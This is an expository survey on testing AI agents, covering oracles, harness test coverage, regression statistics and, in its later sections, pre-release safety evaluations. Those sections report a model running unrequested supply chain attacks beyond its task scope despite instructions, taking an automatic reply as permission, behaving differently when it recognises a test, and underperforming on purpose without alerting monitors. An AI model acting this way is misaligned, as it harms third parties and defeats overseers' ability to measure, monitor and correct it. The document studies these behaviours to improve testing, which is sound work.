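In a preliminary analysis that figure was only 50%, because of errors in two simulator functions. One measured an object's height from the ground instead of the table, so an object resting on the table could count as lifted. The researchers corrected both functions and repeated the runs. A trace-based oracle relies on many more measurements than a final check does, and any of them may be wrong.

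The researchers examined all 263 runs in which the two kinds of oracle disagreed. In one run, the robot left a bottle outside a cabinet, and the closing door then pushed it in. The hand-written check passed this run, but the generated oracle detected the failed step. The paper reports 48 disagreements in which the hand-written check missed something, although its results show only 25 for the three tasks it names.

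In another task, an object sometimes bounced out of its container after the robot had put it in. The generated oracle passed these runs and the hand-written check failed them. Valle and colleagues side with the generated oracle and blame the simulator's unrealistic physics. But the object was not in the container at the end, so a tester would be wise to check both the steps and the final state. Neither check would detect the robot hitting someone, because both test only whether it completed the task.

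### Coverage of harnesses and workflows

Xiong and colleagues measured how well developers test the code that depends on a model's output. They traced the output through the harnesses of ten popular open-source agents and marked every statement it could affect. These statements made up 22% of the code on average but contained 32% of the branches, probably because much of this code decides what to do with a reply.

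The developers' own tests ran 44% of these lines on average and 41% of the branches. The researchers also made small changes to the code to see whether the tests would notice, and the tests caught 34% of the altered versions. The results differed enormously between projects:

| Agent | Lines covered | Branches covered | Altered versions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
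| SWE-agent | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% |

Kimi Code's tests ran nearly all of the relevant lines but still missed 29% of the artificial faults.

The researchers then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests that follow the data formats and order of events the harness requires. It detected 43 of 250 known bugs (17%), compared with two for the best competing tool. In the latest versions of the agents, it found 122 bugs, of which 88 were previously unknown, and the developers have confirmed 69.

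Code coverage gives little information about which actions the model takes. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) instead represents a system's agents and tools as a graph. Its edges show which tools each agent may use, which tools it must not use, and which other agents it can hand work to. In an airline's customer service system, for example, one agent passes requests on, one answers questions, and one changes seat bookings. Only the last may use the tool that updates a seat.

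A language model writes requests intended to exercise each edge, and the program checks the trace to see whether they did. Across ten systems, the tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted uses of tools and 36 of 48 handovers. Tests designed to make agents use forbidden tools succeeded in 23 of 248 cases. For a forbidden edge to count as covered, the trace has to show that the agent refused, that the harness blocked the call or that something else tested the restriction, not just that the agent never used the tool.

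This graph doesn't record the order of events, so full coverage could miss an agent that changes a seat before the passenger has agreed. *VeriGrey* (2026), a tool for testing agents, records the sequence of tool calls with their arguments and uses it to recognise new behaviour. The sequence preserves the order, but if the arguments include free text, almost every run may look new.

### Has the agent become worse?

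Developers also want to know whether a new prompt, tool or model has made an agent worse, which they call a regression. *AgentAssay* defines it as

p_new < p_base − δ,

where p_base and p_new are the success rates before and after the change, and δ is the largest drop that the developer will tolerate.

The paper estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. This estimate is correct for a fall from 90% to 80% if the developer knows the old version's rate exactly. If the developer must also estimate that rate, each version needs more than 200 runs. At $5 to $15 per run, 100 runs of each of 50 tasks would cost between $25,000 and $75,000. The paper's own experiments cost only $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents per run.

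A sequential test can save many of these runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every run. For success rates of 90% and 80%, a failure doubles the ratio, because failures are twice as likely at the lower rate, and a success multiplies it by 8/9. With the same error risks, the developer reports a regression if the ratio reaches 18 and stops without reporting one if it falls to about 0.105. Five failures or 20 successes in a row at the start are enough to end the test. A borderline agent needs more runs, averaging about 54 if its true rate is 90% or 80%, and about 80 if it is 85%. *AgentAssay* reports a saving of 78% in its experiments, which suggests that most of the agents it tested were not borderline.

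The paper also proposes comparing summaries of the traces, including which tools the agent used and how long it reasoned. In its experiments, this had an 86% chance of detecting regressions that pass-or-fail results did not detect at all. However, a change in the summary may be harmless, such as when an agent starts to check its work twice.

Safety regressions are harder to detect because the failures are rare. If the rate of a forbidden action rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the developer needs about 3,200 runs of each version to detect the rise with the same error risks. Testing more tasks also makes a false alarm more likely. With 50 tasks and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 92% even if nothing has changed.

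### What a failure rate refers to

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published results of tests run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%.

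AISI measured these rates after switching off one of the model's safeguards, the classifiers, which are separate programs that normally block such activity. Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The rates might have been lower if the test harness had answered "no". When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others.

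A third model, GPT-5.5, had a rate of zero, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that this came from a smaller set of tests. The uncertainty in the other rates also depends on the number of runs. A rate of 29.2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 43% if it comes from 48 runs, and 25% to 33% if it comes from 480. These intervals are too narrow if many runs share the same few scenarios and so aren't independent.

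Another set of tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI ran Astra on simulated tasks based on its internal use of Codex and reported about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 in 54,218 tasks for Astra, or about one in 1,600, and 73 for Sol.

Both results can be correct. AISI drew on earlier incidents to find situations where a model might overstep its limits, while most of OpenAI's tasks were probably routine. The rate in real use depends on the mix of situations, as it did with the truck's starting positions. If one real task in 10,000 resembled AISI's scenarios and Astra behaved as it did there, a million tasks a day would lead to about 29 such attacks a day, unless other safeguards stopped them.

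### When the planner recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It undermines the premise that a planner behaves in use as it did in the tests. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test has a mode hidden from the tester. If it recognises every test, no test can show how it behaves in use.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests as tests and never fails in those. If it fails at a rate f in the others, the failure rate in the tests is (1 − r)f. With r = 0.8 and f = 10%, the tester sees failures in 2% of runs, although the rate in real use is 10%. More runs only make the estimate of 2% more precise. If the tester sees no failures in 299 runs, that would normally support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. With r = 0.8, the same runs support a bound of about 5% on the rate in real use, and a tester who doesn't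 know r can't calculate that bound.

A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. If it concludes that the targets are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real ones. AISI named this kind of awareness as the main limitation of its results, but its researchers thought Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

Newer models may be better at recognising tests. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to OpenAI's report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Such signs give only a lower limit for r, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

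Testers can look for the effect by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. If the failure rates clearly differ, the premise is false for this model. Equal rates are weaker evidence that the premise holds, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Tasks copied from real use should be harder to recognise as tests, but OpenAI says that evaluation awareness limits the conclusions it can draw from its alignment tests.

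### Reasoning as evidence of internal state

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the tester can read this text, it might count as an observation of the planner's internal state and reduce the number of states that fit a given trace.

One reason to accept a model's written reasoning as evidence is that the model uses that text in its computation. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model can write down an intermediate result and use it many steps later. Testers can also use the text to distinguish between causes that look the same from outside. Eastern Eye reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. From the tool calls alone, AISI could not have told whether the model had misunderstood the limits or ignored them. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, since clearer instructions might correct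 a misunderstanding but not stop a model from ignoring limits it understands.

The argument against relying on a planner's written reasoning is that the text can omit or misrepresent what led to the action. The model also computes with its activations, and it does not have to write down everything that influences its choice. Training that rewards harmless-looking reasoning may change the text without changing the behaviour.

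OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that Astra was less monitorable than Sol, meaning that misbehaviour was harder to detect from its reasoning. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the model writes shorter, more compressed reasoning. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately perform badly without alerting monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI said that it would not tolerate a further decline in monitorability without new ways to check that the model was aligned. Yet according to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, that model was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. He expects the reasoning to lose most of its value as evidence soon, but accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some sabotage attempts.

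How much a tester can learn from harmless-looking reasoning depends on how often the reasoning would reveal a bad intention. Suppose a model intends to break a rule in 10% of runs. If its reasoning reveals the intention in 80% of those runs, a run with no warning sign still has about a 2% chance of involving one. If its reasoning reveals the intention in only 20% of them, the chance is about 8%. A plain statement that the model is about to break a rule is much stronger evidence, and the tester can check it against the action that follows.

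A tester can also edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there to see whether the action changes. If the model takes the same action regardless of the edits, the reasoning is poor evidence of how it chose. This test requires access to the full reasoning and the ability to change it, which providers that show only a summary don't allow.
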